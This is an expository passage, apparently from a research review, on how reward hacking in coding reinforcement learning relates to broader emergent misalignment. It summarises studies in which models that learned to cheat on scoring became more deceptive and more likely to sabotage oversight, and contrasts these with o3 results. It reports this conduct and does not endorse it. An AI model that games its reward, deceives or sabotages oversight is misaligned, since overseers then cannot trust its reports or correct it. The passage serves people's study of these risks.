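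Reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored, can arise in an ordinary coding sandbox, whereas insecure code and deliberately bad advice are artificial training material. Wang and colleagues report a preliminary test with real coding tasks. A model that had learned to cheat showed no misalignment on their main test (a score of 0%), but it was more deceptive in other settings and more likely to sabotage oversight. Its toxic persona feature was also more active.

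Anthropic's 2025 study *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* links broader misalignment to cheating in the kind of RL the company uses for its own models. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) also treats reward hacking as a cause of emergent misalignment and reports that fine-tuning on artificial documents does not prevent it.

RL on capabilities doesn't always have this effect. Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran some of the tests from Anthropic's study on o3 and found no misaligned answers and no sign of the malicious characters that Wang and colleagues had seen. Successful reward hacking was very rare in o3's training, so this result doesn't contradict the others. It suggests that the behavior rewarded in training matters more than whether training takes place in a sandbox. None of these experiments changed the set of available actions, but they show that what a model learns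 on coding tasks can affect its conduct in situations the training environment never contained.
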